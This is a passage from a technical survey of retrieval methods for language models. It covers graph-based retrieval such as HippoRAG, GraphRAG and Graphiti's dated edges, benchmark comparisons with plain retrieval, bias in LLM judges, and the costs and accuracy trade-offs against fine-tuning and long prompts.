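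The full method also gives less starting weight to entities that occur in many passages, much as BM25 gives less weight to common words. Without this adjustment, the share of needed passages that ranked in the top five fell from 72.9% to 70.9%.

How much HippoRAG helps depends on the questions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions built around named entities, its top five results contained every needed passage for 75.7% of questions, compared with 37.1% for ColBERTv2, a multi-vector search model. On MuSiQue, the figures were 22.4% and 16.1%. On HotpotQA, where the questions depend less on combining passages, HippoRAG did slightly worse than ColBERTv2, at 57.9% compared with 59.0%.

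Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues sorted 100 of HippoRAG's errors on MuSiQue by cause. In 48 cases, the entities that the model extracted from the question were not enough to guide the search. For example, from "When was one internet browser's version of Windows 8 made accessible?" it extracted only "Windows 8", so the search had no information about browsers. Wrong or missing triples caused 28 errors, and the PageRank step caused 24. PageRank ignores the names of relations, so a person's birthplace counts as much as the place where they died.

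A year later, *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) introduced HippoRAG 2, which addresses the largest group of errors. It compares the whole question with whole triples, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. It also adds every passage to the graph as a node, with an edge to each entity in the passage, so the walk can start from passages whose wording resembles the question. On three sets of linked questions, the top five results contained 87.1% of the needed passages. This fell to 81.0% without the passage nodes, and to 74.6% when the program went back to matching only the question's entities.

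### Summarising clusters of entities

Some questions have no entity to start from. If a user asks for the main complaints in 5,000 support tickets, the answer depends on the whole collection, so retrieving ten chunks is not enough. Darren Edge and colleagues at Microsoft designed GraphRAG for such questions in 2024. The name has since become a general term for retrieval with graphs.

Microsoft's system extracts a graph from the text. A clustering algorithm then groups entities with many edges between them into communities, and those into larger communities. A language model writes a report on each community in advance. A local search handles questions about particular entities by retrieving their neighbourhoods in the graph and the reports on small communities. Questions about the whole collection go to a global search, which uses the reports on large communities.

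These reports make the graph harder to keep up to date. HippoRAG can add a new document by adding nodes and edges, but a system of summaries has to rewrite every report that the document affects. Each level of summary also drops details. The entity graph may not be essential, since RAPTOR, another system from 2024, groups chunks by similarity and summarises the groups at several levels without extracting entities or relations.

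### Facts with start and end dates

An ordinary triple has no dates, so a graph can hold both (Northwind, is on, Basic plan) and (Northwind, is on, Pro plan) with no sign of which is current. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory service for agents that adds dates to the graph's edges. Its graph software, Graphiti, is open source. According to *ElephantBroker* (2026), Zep's graph has three tiers: the original messages, the entities and facts extracted from them, and summaries of clusters.

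Each edge in Graphiti has four date fields. The first two, valid_at and invalid_at, record when the fact became true and stopped being true. The other two, created_at and expired_at, record when the system stored the fact and when it marked it as no longer true. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, calls the first timeline valid time and the second transaction time.

Suppose an agent reads on 5 January 2026 that a customer, Northwind, has been on the Basic plan since 1 January. On 20 April it reads that Northwind moved to the Pro plan on 1 April. The program closes the old edge and adds a new one.

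| Fact | valid_at | invalid_at | created_at | expired_at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwind, is on, Basic plan | 1 January | 1 April | 5 January | 20 April |
| Northwind, is on, Pro plan | 1 April | none | 20 April | none |

To find Northwind's plan on 15 March, a program looks for the edge whose valid_at is on or before that date and whose invalid_at is later or empty. This gives the Basic plan. For 10 April, the same test gives the Pro plan.

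If the agent quoted the Basic price on 10 April, its developer can use the second timeline to find out why. Checking that date against created_at and expired_at returns the Basic plan, because the news of the change arrived ten days later. The agent's information was out of date, so the developer can rule out that the agent ignored what was in the store. Graphiti's documentation gives a similar example, in which a company changes its chief executive.

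A plain store of dated messages could also answer the question about 15 March if the search returned both messages and the model compared the dates correctly. With the graph, a program can compare the dates, which should matter more when a fact has changed many times. *Time and Space* (2026) lists several other recent memory systems that record when an event happened separately from when it was stored.

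The accuracy of the dates depends on the language model that Zep uses to fill in valid_at and invalid_at. The model sometimes has to convert phrases such as "2 years ago" into dates, using the date of the message. The program must also detect that the new fact replaces the old one. If it filed the April message under a separate node called "Northwind Ltd", the Basic edge would stay open and the graph would give the wrong plan from then on. According to Zep's documentation, the date fields do not establish that a fact is true.

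Storing dates does not guarantee that a search uses them. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes how Graphiti combines embedding search, BM25 and graph traversal. None of these methods favours facts from the right period by itself, and *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time during retrieval. A developer who wants the plan on 15 March should therefore filter the edges by date.

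### Graph and plain retrieval on the same documents

Han and colleagues' study, first released in 2025 and published at a conference in August 2026, is the most thorough comparison of graph and plain retrieval on documents. All the methods used chunks of about 256 tokens, the same embedding model and the same answering models. GPT-4o-mini built the graphs. The table gives results with Llama 3.1 8B as the answering model. The first two columns are F1 scores and the third is the percentage of correct answers.

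| Method | Natural Questions (one fact) | HotpotQA (linked facts) | MultiHop-RAG (linked facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 |
| Triples with source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |

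Plain retrieval did best on questions that need one fact. On questions that need linked facts, the best graph methods beat it by only about three points. Collecting triples from the graph did badly everywhere, even with the source text added, partly because many of the answers were missing from the graph.

*When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) tested seven graph systems and likewise found that plain retrieval matched or beat them at looking up simple facts. It suggests that the extra material from the graph can act as noise when one passage already contains the answer.

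Results on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles, varied by question type. On questions about time, local search answered 50.6% correctly and plain retrieval 30.7%. On questions that required an inference, plain retrieval did better, answering 92.2% correctly compared with 86.9% for local search. Some questions had no answer in the articles, and plain retrieval correctly declined 96.0% of them. Global search declined only 19.3%, so its broad summaries seem to have led the model to answer without evidence.

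Part of the graph's advantage came from giving the model more text. On MultiHop-RAG, local search added an average of 9,770 tokens to the prompt, compared with 3,631 for plain retrieval. Han and colleagues therefore reran plain retrieval with enough chunks to match local search's length, using the larger Llama 3.1 70B to write the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Inference | Comparison | Time | No answer available | Overall |
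|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, 10 chunks | 94.9 | 56.3 | 25.7 | 91.4 | 65.8 |
| Plain retrieval, matched length | 96.0 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 88.7 | 71.0 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 92.0 | 60.2 | 49.1 | 88.7 | 71.2 |

With equal amounts of text, the graph's overall lead fell from 5.4 points to 0.2. Han and colleagues emphasise that it still led on comparisons and on questions about time, but the lead on comparisons was only 0.6 points, so its remaining advantage is mainly the 5.3 points on questions about time. They did not test a graph with start and end dates like Graphiti's, so their results don't show how much such dates would add.

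A better graph may widen the gap between the 70B and 8B models. Local search with the 70B model scored 71.2% when GPT-4o-mini built the graph and 75.1% when GPT-4o built it. With the 8B model, the better graph made almost no difference.

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used Llama 3.3 70B to compare HippoRAG 2 with plain retrieval using NV-Embed-v2, a strong embedding model. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, HippoRAG 2 had an F1 of 71.0, compared with 61.5 for plain retrieval. Its lead was about three points on MuSiQue and on LV-Eval, a harder set of linked questions, but only 0.2 on HotpotQA. On the other three sets, which covered single facts and long stories, it led by between 0.2 and 1.4 points. The older graph and summary systems did worse than plain retrieval on average. Across all seven sets, Microsoft's GraphRAG averaged 49.6, the original HippoRAG 53.1 and plain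 retrieval 57.0.

Scores on single-fact questions are a weak measure of retrieval, because models can answer many of them from training. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 54.9 with no retrieved text, 61.9 with plain retrieval and 63.3 with HippoRAG 2. Training would help less with questions about private documents, so the differences between methods could be larger there.

### Overview questions and biased judges

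Questions about a whole collection rarely have one correct answer, so researchers often ask a language model to choose the better of two answers. Early studies using this method reported large gains for graphs. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the apparent gain came from how the tests worked.

In a comparison of LightRAG with itself under the usual procedure, GPT-4o-mini preferred one set of answers 90% of the time, although two sets from the same system should win about equally often. Several biases combined to produce this result, including the judge's preference for whichever answer came first and for longer answers. With answers of about 200 tokens, a difference of 25 tokens could produce a gap of more than 50 points in the win rate. Repeating a comparison could also change the winner. In five runs of the same comparison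 between plain retrieval and a graph system, each side won twice and one run was a tie.

The questions in earlier studies were also a problem. A model wrote them from short summaries of the documents. When Zeng and colleagues applied this method to a Harry Potter novel, it produced questions that cannot be answered from the book, such as how to predict box office success from a dataset.

A later test compared LightRAG with plain retrieval on new questions, written from specific parts of a knowledge graph and the text behind them. A program brought each pair of answers to similar lengths, and the judge scored the pair in both orders, with ties allowed. The whole test was repeated 25 times. On a collection of agriculture textbooks, LightRAG's developers had reported that it beat plain retrieval on 66.7% of questions. In the new test it won 39.1%, and plain retrieval came out slightly ahead.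 The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the older test did not allow ties and usually more than 20% of the new comparisons were ties.

In a test by Zeng and colleagues, FastGraphRAG, which ranks entities with personalized PageRank, did best, followed by Microsoft's GraphRAG, plain retrieval and LightRAG. It led all but LightRAG by less than ten points. The advantage of graphs over plain retrieval generally grew with the size of the collection. The gains were small even though the test may have favoured graph methods by drawing its questions from a graph.

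Han and colleagues also found that the order of the answers affected the judge's verdicts. For meeting summaries, GPT-4o judged local GraphRAG more comprehensive than plain retrieval in 97% of cases with one order and 12% with the other. GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to order but still affected.

On the same meetings, with results averaged over the two orders, GPT-4o preferred global search to plain retrieval for the diversity of its summaries in 91% of cases, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 57%. Both judges considered plain retrieval more comprehensive, GPT-4o in 71% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 97%. Most of the questions were about particular people or events, so the test did not suit global search. Cluster summaries may still be useful for questions that call for an overview, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the early win rates suggested.

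Graphs still had an advantage on linked facts in the tests with fixed correct answers, where the criticism of biased judges does not apply. But Zeng and colleagues note that models may have seen the public questions and answers from those tests during training.

### What it costs to build and search a graph

Han and colleagues timed each method on MultiHop-RAG. Preparing the index or graph took 135 seconds for plain retrieval, 5,560 seconds for Microsoft's GraphRAG (about 41 times as long), and 7,702 seconds for the method that collects triples. Running all the searches took 1,724 seconds with plain retrieval and 1,249 with GraphRAG. The triple method took 14,434 seconds because its searches involved calls to a language model and several steps through the graph.

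On LongBench-v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents, plain retrieval used 32.9 million tokens in total and HippoRAG 2 used 220.6 million. The relative difference in price is probably larger, because almost all of plain retrieval's tokens went through an embedding model, while HippoRAG 2 sent 184.5 million through a language model, which usually costs more per token. HippoRAG 2 correctly answered 40.3% of questions about several documents, against 35.1% for plain retrieval, but it did worse on questions about a single document, with 33.8% against 37.5%.

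A graph of a fixed collection only has to be built once, and many questions can then use it. An agent's memory grows with every session, so its developer has to keep extracting new facts. Searching the graph can also use many tokens. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, HippoRAG 2 used 17.4 million tokens, including 11.3 million for language-model calls during retrieval. Plain retrieval used 4.9 million in total.

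A developer can limit the computation needed for search by using the graph only for some questions. Han and colleagues had a model send factual questions to plain retrieval and questions that needed reasoning to the graph. On MultiHop-RAG, with the 70B model, this routing improved on the better single method by 1.1%. Running both methods on every question and giving the model all the results improved on the better single method by 6.4%, because each method answered some questions that the other missed. The combined approach requires two searches per question and a longer prompt.

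## Retrieval compared with fine-tuning and with long prompts

Plain and graph retrieval both leave the model unchanged and select a small amount of text for each query. A developer can instead fine-tune the model on the documents or put all of them into the prompt. Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, but the model may fail to produce them when a question is worded differently or requires combining them. Long prompts became more reliable and much cheaper during 2026, though they still cost several times as much per query as a simple search.

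### What each method changes

| | Fine-tuning | Everything in the prompt | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's weights | The context, with the same text for every query | The context, with different text for each query |
| Updating a fact | Another training run | Edit the text | Edit the record and its index entry |
| Deleting a fact | Retrain from an earlier copy of the model | Remove the text | Remove the record and anything derived from it |
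| Tracing an answer | The weights keep no record of sources | The model can cite a line | The program knows which records it supplied |
| Cost per query | The question alone | All the stored text | A search and a few thousand tokens |
| Cost per change | Training and retesting | Processing the changed prompt again | Embedding the changed chunks |

Fine-tuning and retrieval differ most clearly in how a developer deletes a record. If a customer asks a company to erase an address that was used in fine-tuning, a developer cannot look it up in the model's weights. The dependable method is to go back to a copy of the model from before fine-tuning and repeat the training without that record. With retrieval, the developer has to delete the record and any summaries, notes or triples that a program made from it.

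*Generation-Augmented Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that each round of fine-tuning also requires careful validation because it risks catastrophic forgetting.

Keeping the text outside the model only partly solves the problem of tracing an answer to its sources. A program can list the chunks it supplied, but the list does not show which ones the model used, and models often cite their evidence incompletely.

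### A test on events from 2024

In January 2026, researchers at the University of California, Irvine compared retrieval with two kinds of fine-tuning. The first kind trains on raw text. The model reads the documents and adjusts its weights to predict each token from the ones before it, which means minimising

−Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The second kind, supervised fine-tuning, trains on questions with their correct answers.

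Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, used three models with about 7 billion weights each, all trained before 2024. They collected Wikipedia descriptions of 2024 events in the United States and cut them into 200-token passages. For each passage, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two multiple-choice questions meant to require more than one piece of information. This gave over 10,000 four-option questions, so guessing would score 0.25.

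For retrieval, the program cut the articles into overlapping chunks of 1,000 tokens, found 20 by embedding search, reranked them, and put the best four into the prompt along with three worked examples. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Alone | Trained on raw text | With retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.276 | 0.320 | 0.654 | 0.813 |
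| Llama 2 7B | 0.278 | 0.329 | 0.672 | 0.832 |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 0.326 | 0.392 | 0.753 | 0.884 |

Retrieval more than doubled every model's score, while training on raw text added only 4 to 7 points. Supervised fine-tuning scored highest, but its score reflects practice on similar questions as well as knowledge of the facts. The supervised models trained on questions from DeepSeek and were tested on questions from GPT-4 about the same events, so a training question could contain the fact that a test question asked for. The models could also learn from thousands of examples what a correct option tends to look like.

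The scoring also differed. The supervised models had an extra output layer trained to pick one of the options. For the other methods, Yang and colleagues took the option letter to which the model gave the highest probability, so a model could pick the wrong letter because it handled the format badly, even if it could answer the question in another format.

The results on QASC, an older set of science questions with eight options, suggest that practice with the test format matters a great deal. Across seven fields of science, Mistral-7B scored between 0.341 and 0.362 alone, between 0.595 and 0.641 with retrieval, and between 0.783 and 0.812 after supervised fine-tuning. The gain from fine-tuning was almost as large as on the 2024 events, although much of the science was probably already in the models' training data. Training a model on questions about other events and then testing it on the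 2024 events would have shown how much of the gain comes from practice with the format.

The result for raw text may be too low. For this training, Yang and colleagues cut the articles into 1,000-token chunks that overlapped by 200 tokens, but their general settings limit each training sequence to 300 tokens. If that limit applied here, the models saw less than 40% of the text. Yang and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computation.

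None of the comparisons combined retrieval with supervised training. All three models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. The figures are therefore better evidence that retrieval helps with new facts than of how large the gap would be today.

### Why a trained fact can be hard to reach

A model may learn a fact but fail to produce it when the question is phrased in a new way. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated learning from recall by using invented countries and capitals. They first trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on the same 1,000 facts. One copy's training text contained only statements, such as "The capital of A is B". The other's presented each fact in five forms, including a question and a short dialogue. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

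The table shows how often each copy completed a request with the correct new capital.

| Request | First trained on statements | First trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

Both copies had learned the new facts about equally well. The first could not produce them after "- Capital of X:", and training four times as long on the statements left its accuracy there at zero. To check that the model had stored the facts, Jang and colleagues replaced the numbers it computes just before its answer with those from the familiar request. Accuracy on the failing request rose from 0% to 96.3%.

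Developers often train a model on many paraphrases of a fact to make it easier to recall. In this experiment, the kind of rewording mattered more than the amount. Accuracy on "- Capital of X:" reached 38.1% with 5% exposure to other forms of request, but only 0.3% with the same exposure to paraphrased statements. Probably no fixed number of paraphrases works for every fact, because the number needed depends on which forms the model already handles and how people will ask.

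The skill also carried over between subjects. Earlier practice with currencies raised the average score on "- Capital of X:" and "The capital of X:" from 1.2% to 94.4%, and practice with deliberately wrong capitals raised it to 68.1%. Commercial models have already been trained extensively on questions and instructions, so they are unlikely to fail as completely as the first copy did. Jang and colleagues tested models with at most about 1.5 billion weights. Even their better copy did poorly on "X's capital is", which shared less wording with its training.

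### Combining facts from training and from context

Larger models have a related problem with facts that they need to reverse or combine. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents into its context. It tests both methods with questions whose answers follow from the documents.

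One test used 3,600 training examples about fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The model then had to choose the name that matched a description. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero, worse than guessing, because it consistently chose names that had appeared after descriptions in training. With the documents in context, the model answered almost every question correctly.

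Another test replaced real categories and properties with nonsense words, so that the model could not rely on what it already knew. For example, if "gruds" are a kind of "abmes" and all "abmes" are "rony", then "gruds" are "rony". The model had 2,200 short documents about 110 such categories. It again did better on reversals and on combined facts when the information was in context than after fine-tuning. With fine-tuning alone, it still did better than chance on the reversals, perhaps because other documents supported the same conclusions. With both methods, it struggled with categories that had only one fact in the documents.

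These results favour retrieval when a question requires inference, provided that the search finds every fact involved. Lampinen and colleagues avoided the need to search by giving the model the whole set of documents. For the largest sets, which repeated many facts, they gave it only an eighth of the documents because its answers got worse as the context grew.

They also found a way to improve fine-tuning. A model reads the documents in context and writes rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that link one document to the others. Developers add this text to the training data. On the celebrity test, fine-tuning with the additions worked about as well as reading the documents in context, and on several other tests it worked better. The extra computation happens once, before training. Later queries need no documents in the prompt, but adding a new fact requires writing new conclusions and training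 again. Gemini 1.5 Flash is now several generations old, so newer models may need less help.

### Learning from an agent's past runs

Developers face the same choice with records of an agent's earlier work. They can store each run and retrieve similar ones when a new task begins, or they can train the model on the runs that succeeded.

A retrieved run can help with the very next task, and a person can delete it if it contains a mistake. But the run takes up context, and the search has to match similar tasks even when their descriptions differ. Training removes the need for a search but usually requires many runs. If a run succeeded despite a pointless or risky step, training on it may teach the agent to repeat that step.

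Lampinen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence in a preliminary experiment on procedures. They invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions, similar to taking a derivative. The model saw examples of some combinations of the rules and had to apply others. Putting the examples in context worked better than fine-tuning on them, especially when there were few. An agent that has completed a task only a handful of times also has few examples to learn from, although its runs are much longer and messier than the ones in this experiment.

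Training seems better suited to habits that apply across many tasks. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, practice with currencies taught a way of answering that also worked for capitals. Search-R1 likewise trains a general skill, how to search. An agent could learn such skills through training and retrieve particulars, such as which command fixed a certain server last month.

This division is an inference from separate experiments. The test of Search-R1 compared it with prompted models and one-shot retrieval, so it does not show whether an agent would have done as well by retrieving the successful searches as examples. A direct test would compare two agents on new tasks, one that can retrieve the text of past runs and one trained on the same runs.

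### Why accuracy falls as prompts grow

Putting the whole store into the prompt removes the risk that a search will miss something. The model then has to find the relevant lines through attention, which weighs the earlier tokens to compute the next one. The weights in one attention calculation add up to 1, so each added token can take weight away from the relevant lines.

A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose the needed token has a score of s and each of n other tokens has a score of 0. The needed token's share is then

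eˢ / (eˢ + n).

When s is 10, the share is 69% among 10,000 other tokens and 2% among a million. To keep the share at 69% among a million, the score would have to rise by about 4.6. Real models perform many such calculations in each layer, and training can make them more selective, so accuracy does not have to fall in the same way. Distractors make the problem worse because they also score well. For example, an old address resembles the current one far more than a random sentence does.

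Long prompts can cause errors even when they contain all the necessary information. Banerjee and colleagues cite two studies. Yufeng Du and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy declined with longer contexts even when the model had located the evidence perfectly. Nelson Liu and colleagues (2024) found that models did worse when the information was in the middle of the input than at the beginning or end.

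In Banerjee and colleagues' own tests, the results depended heavily on the task. One test hid two related facts among unrelated sentences. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every text length up to a million characters (roughly 200,000 tokens).

Another test was harder because the question and the evidence shared few words. To answer "Which character cannot eat Brandade?", the model had to find a line describing Stuart as a vegan and connect it to the fact that the dish contains fish. On texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, Claude Sonnet and Gemini models scored 9 to 19 points higher when prompted to cite line numbers. The evidence was in the context either way, so the request for citations helped the models use it. One open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, did not improve.

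Retrieval also had trouble with the questions that required inference. To include everything needed to answer them, the search had to return about 1,900 characters of a 10,000-character text and more than 202,000 characters of a million-character text. That is about a fifth of the text in both cases, so retrieval shortened the text much less than it does when a question closely resembles its answer.

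Models released in 2026 are much better at finding items in long prompts. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, reports GPT-6 Astra's scores on an OpenAI test that hides eight similar items in a long text. The model scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens.

Tasks with many linked steps still become harder as the prompt gets longer. The GraphWalks benchmark fills the prompt with the edges of a graph, and the model must list the nodes that meet some condition. When this required following edges outwards from a starting node, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had an F1 of 91.1 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with 1 million, according to the website Agentpedia. The older Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. When the model only had to list the nodes that point directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at 1 million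 tokens. Newer models have since replaced both, but the pattern suggests that a long prompt is riskier when the model has to assemble the answer from many places than when the answer is stated somewhere in the prompt.

### What a long prompt costs

Anthropic's *Claude Platform* listed a price of $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 in late November 2026. At that price, the input for a query costs $4.00 with a history of 1,000,000 tokens and $0.024 with 6,000 retrieved tokens, about 167 times less, while the answer costs the same in both cases.

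Prompt caching narrows the gap. The provider keeps the model's calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same text. For Opus 5.5, writing to the cache costs $5 per million tokens and reading from it costs $0.20. Retrieved text usually differs from one query to the next, so the table gives its cost without caching.

| Queries in quick succession | Full history, no cache | Full history, cached | 6,000 retrieved tokens |
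|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $0.024 |
| 10 | $40.00 | $6.80 | $0.24 |
| 100 | $400.00 | $24.80 | $2.40 |

Caching costs less in total than resending the history from the second query onward. After the first, each cached query costs $0.20, about eight times as much as retrieval. These prices are for a cache that lasts five minutes. If the user returns after a longer break, the program has to write the history to the cache again for $5.00, which is more than sending it without a cache. In Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a price list from August, writing to a cache that lasts an hour costs twice the normal input price. At that ratio, writing the history to a one-hour cache would cost $8.00 for Opus 5.5.

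Correcting an early line in a long prompt can also take a lot of computation, because the cache works only up to the first difference between two prompts and the model has to process everything after it again. Adding the correction at the end avoids this but leaves the outdated line in the context.

An agent multiplies these costs because it sends its context to the model at every step. Over a 50-step task, a history of 1,000,000 tokens costs $200 without caching and $14.80 with it. Retrieving 6,000 tokens at the start and keeping them in context costs $1.20 without caching and about $0.09 with it. These figures exclude the text the agent produces and reads during the task.

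More thorough searches reduce retrieval's cost advantage. Suresh and colleagues' agent used about 52,000 tokens per question, which would cost roughly $0.21 at Opus 5.5's input price, about the same as reading the entire history from a cache. Developers also pay to embed the initial documents and each later addition.

In October 2026, Google charged $2 per million input tokens for its third-generation Pro model, or $4 if the prompt exceeded 200,000 tokens. It also charged $4.50 an hour to store a million tokens in a cache, so storing the full history for an hour cost more than sending it once.

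Cached prompts are becoming cheaper relative to retrieval. With Claude Fable 5, reading a million cached tokens cost $1.00, about 17 times the price of 6,000 fresh tokens. With Fable 5.2, released in November, it costs $0.20, about four times the price of 6,000 fresh tokens. If the documents rarely change and questions are frequent, a developer may reasonably pay the difference to avoid missed retrievals.

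A store can also outgrow the context window. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's limit as 922,000 input tokens, so the history in this example would not fit. Claude's window of 1 million tokens has to hold the question and the answer as well as the history. Retrieval can still return 6,000 tokens from a store of 10 million, although the right ones become harder to find as the store grows.

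### Using the methods together

One compromise is to retrieve many chunks and give the model a fairly long prompt. The search then doesn't have to rank the right chunk near the top, and the model still reads only a small part of the store. In Banerjee and colleagues' test on news articles, the models answered more questions correctly with 200 chunks than with ten, though fewer than with the full articles. Two hundred chunks are about 51,000 tokens, which cost $0.20 per query with Opus 5.5.

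Coding agents combine long contexts with notes and search. When GPT-6 Astra fills its context window in OpenAI's Codex, it can keep notes for the next window and search the earlier ones, so it can still find a requirement or test result that the notes omit. Previously, Codex compressed the earlier work into a summary each time the window filled, and each summary could lose details.

For specialised knowledge, Li, Chen and colleagues train a small expert model on a private collection and leave the main model unchanged. For each question, the program converts the expert's internal calculations into a fixed number of vectors and adds them to the main model's input in place of retrieved text. This keeps the prompt short and protects the main model's general abilities. However, updating a fact still requires training the expert, and a person cannot read the vectors to check where an answer came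 from.

Developers can also train a model to make better use of the text it receives. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, used reinforcement learning to make models quote the document as they reason. The training rewards a correct answer and gives a further reward for each quoted passage s:

r = 1 − L(s | x, c) / L(s).

L(s) measures how hard the passage s is for a separate, fixed model to predict without context. L(s | x, c) measures how hard it is to predict once that model has seen the question x and the document c. If the document lowers the measure from 3.0 to 0.6, the reward is 0.8. An exact quotation of an irrelevant passage could also score well, since copied text is easy to predict, so the model being trained still needs the reward for correct answers to learn which passages matter.

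On LongBench v2, Qwen3-8B scored 26.6% after supervised training, 32.8% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer, and 36.2% with the reward for quotations. The training documents had at most 32,000 tokens, but the benefit extended to longer ones. On questions that required linking facts in texts of 128,000 tokens, the model scored 30.5% after supervised training, 30.4% with the answer-only reward, and 45.6% with the reward for quotations. On simple searches for a hidden item at that length, the fully trained model scored slightly lower than before (58.6% compared with 61.6%). The training therefore improved the model's use of the text more than its ability to find a line in it.

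## Whether retrieval makes answers more accurate

Retrieval usually lets a language model answer more questions correctly, especially questions about events after its training. But a model with retrieved text in its context also tends to decline fewer questions, so the number of false answers does not always fall. The sources it cites may not support what it wrote.

### Correct, false and declined answers

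For any set of questions, let C be the share that a model answers correctly, F the share it answers falsely and A the share it declines to answer. Then

C + F + A = 1.

Accuracy often means C, the share of all questions answered correctly. Some studies leave out declined questions and report C / (C + F), the share of given answers that are correct, where F is the share of all questions answered falsely.

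Faithfulness is whether an answer agrees with the retrieved text, and it is measured separately from accuracy. A faithful answer can be false if the text is wrong or out of date. A model can also give a correct answer that is unfaithful, for example by ignoring an outdated passage and relying on what it learned in training.

The figures in this table are invented, to show how accuracy and false answers can rise together.

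| 100 questions (invented figures) | Correct | False | Declined | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 30 | 15 | 55 | 67% |
| With retrieval | 60 | 25 | 15 | 71% |

With retrieval, the model answers 40 questions it would otherwise have declined, 30 correctly and 10 incorrectly. Both measures of accuracy improve, but retrieval still leaves the user worse off if one false answer does more harm than three correct ones do good.

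In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much retrieval reduced refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval and 18.6% with it, so any false answers it gave with retrieval were new. GPT-4o's refusal rate changed little, from 34.4% to 31.2%.

Retrieval can reduce refusals without increasing false answers. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several passages to answer, retrieval cut the refusals of Mistral 7B, a small model, from 29.8% to 11.8%. Its false answers also fell, from 63.6% to 59.4%, as its correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%.

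### Facts newer than the model's training

The clearest recent evidence that retrieval helps comes from *Retrieved but Not Read*, an October 2026 study at Imperial College London. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as an athlete's club or a company's chief executive. In one task, the models judged whether a claim was accurate. There were two claims for each fact, one current and one outdated, so guessing would be right half the time.

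In the controlled test, every model received the same ten search results for a given claim and could open the pages behind them. The table shows how many claims, out of about 445, each model judged correctly and incorrectly. The model declined to judge the rest.

| Model | Right, no search | Wrong, no search | Right, with search | Wrong, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 184 | 153 | 387 | 45 |
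| GLM-5.3-Flash | 104 | 90 | 361 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 123 | 394 | 29 |
| gemma-4-31b | 118 | 140 | 271 | 80 |
| qwen3-8b | 129 | 92 | 303 | 52 |

Without search, the models were close to guessing. They judged more claims and made fewer mistakes when they could search. Walters and colleagues exclude refusals when they calculate accuracy, and by that measure search added 27 to 42 percentage points. Some gains are larger if refusals count as failures. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, judged about 23% of all claims correctly without search and about 81% with it.

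The controlled test favoured retrieval, because the researchers added the page with the right answer whenever the search engine left it out of the top ten results, which happened for 62 of 223 facts. But Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, did even better with OpenAI's own live search, getting 97.5% of its judgements right.

Most of the remaining errors occurred when the models did not read the pages they had found. A search result shows only a title and a short extract from the page, called a snippet. With live search, Luna answered from snippets alone in 53.6% of cases. Across all the models in the controlled test, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were outdated, compared with 1.3% of those that cited a page the model had opened.

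The models may have opened fewer pages for some kinds of question, but a smaller experiment suggests that reading the pages matters. It used 50 outdated claims about athletes who had changed clubs. With search results to choose from, gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of the claims, all without opening a page. When the prompt already included the athlete's Wikipedia page, it accepted none. The smaller qwen3-8b improved less, from 16 errors in 49 claims to 8.

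### Whether the retrieved text is enough to answer

A wrong answer after retrieval can mean that the model misused the text or that the text did not contain the answer. To separate the two, Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient for a question if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

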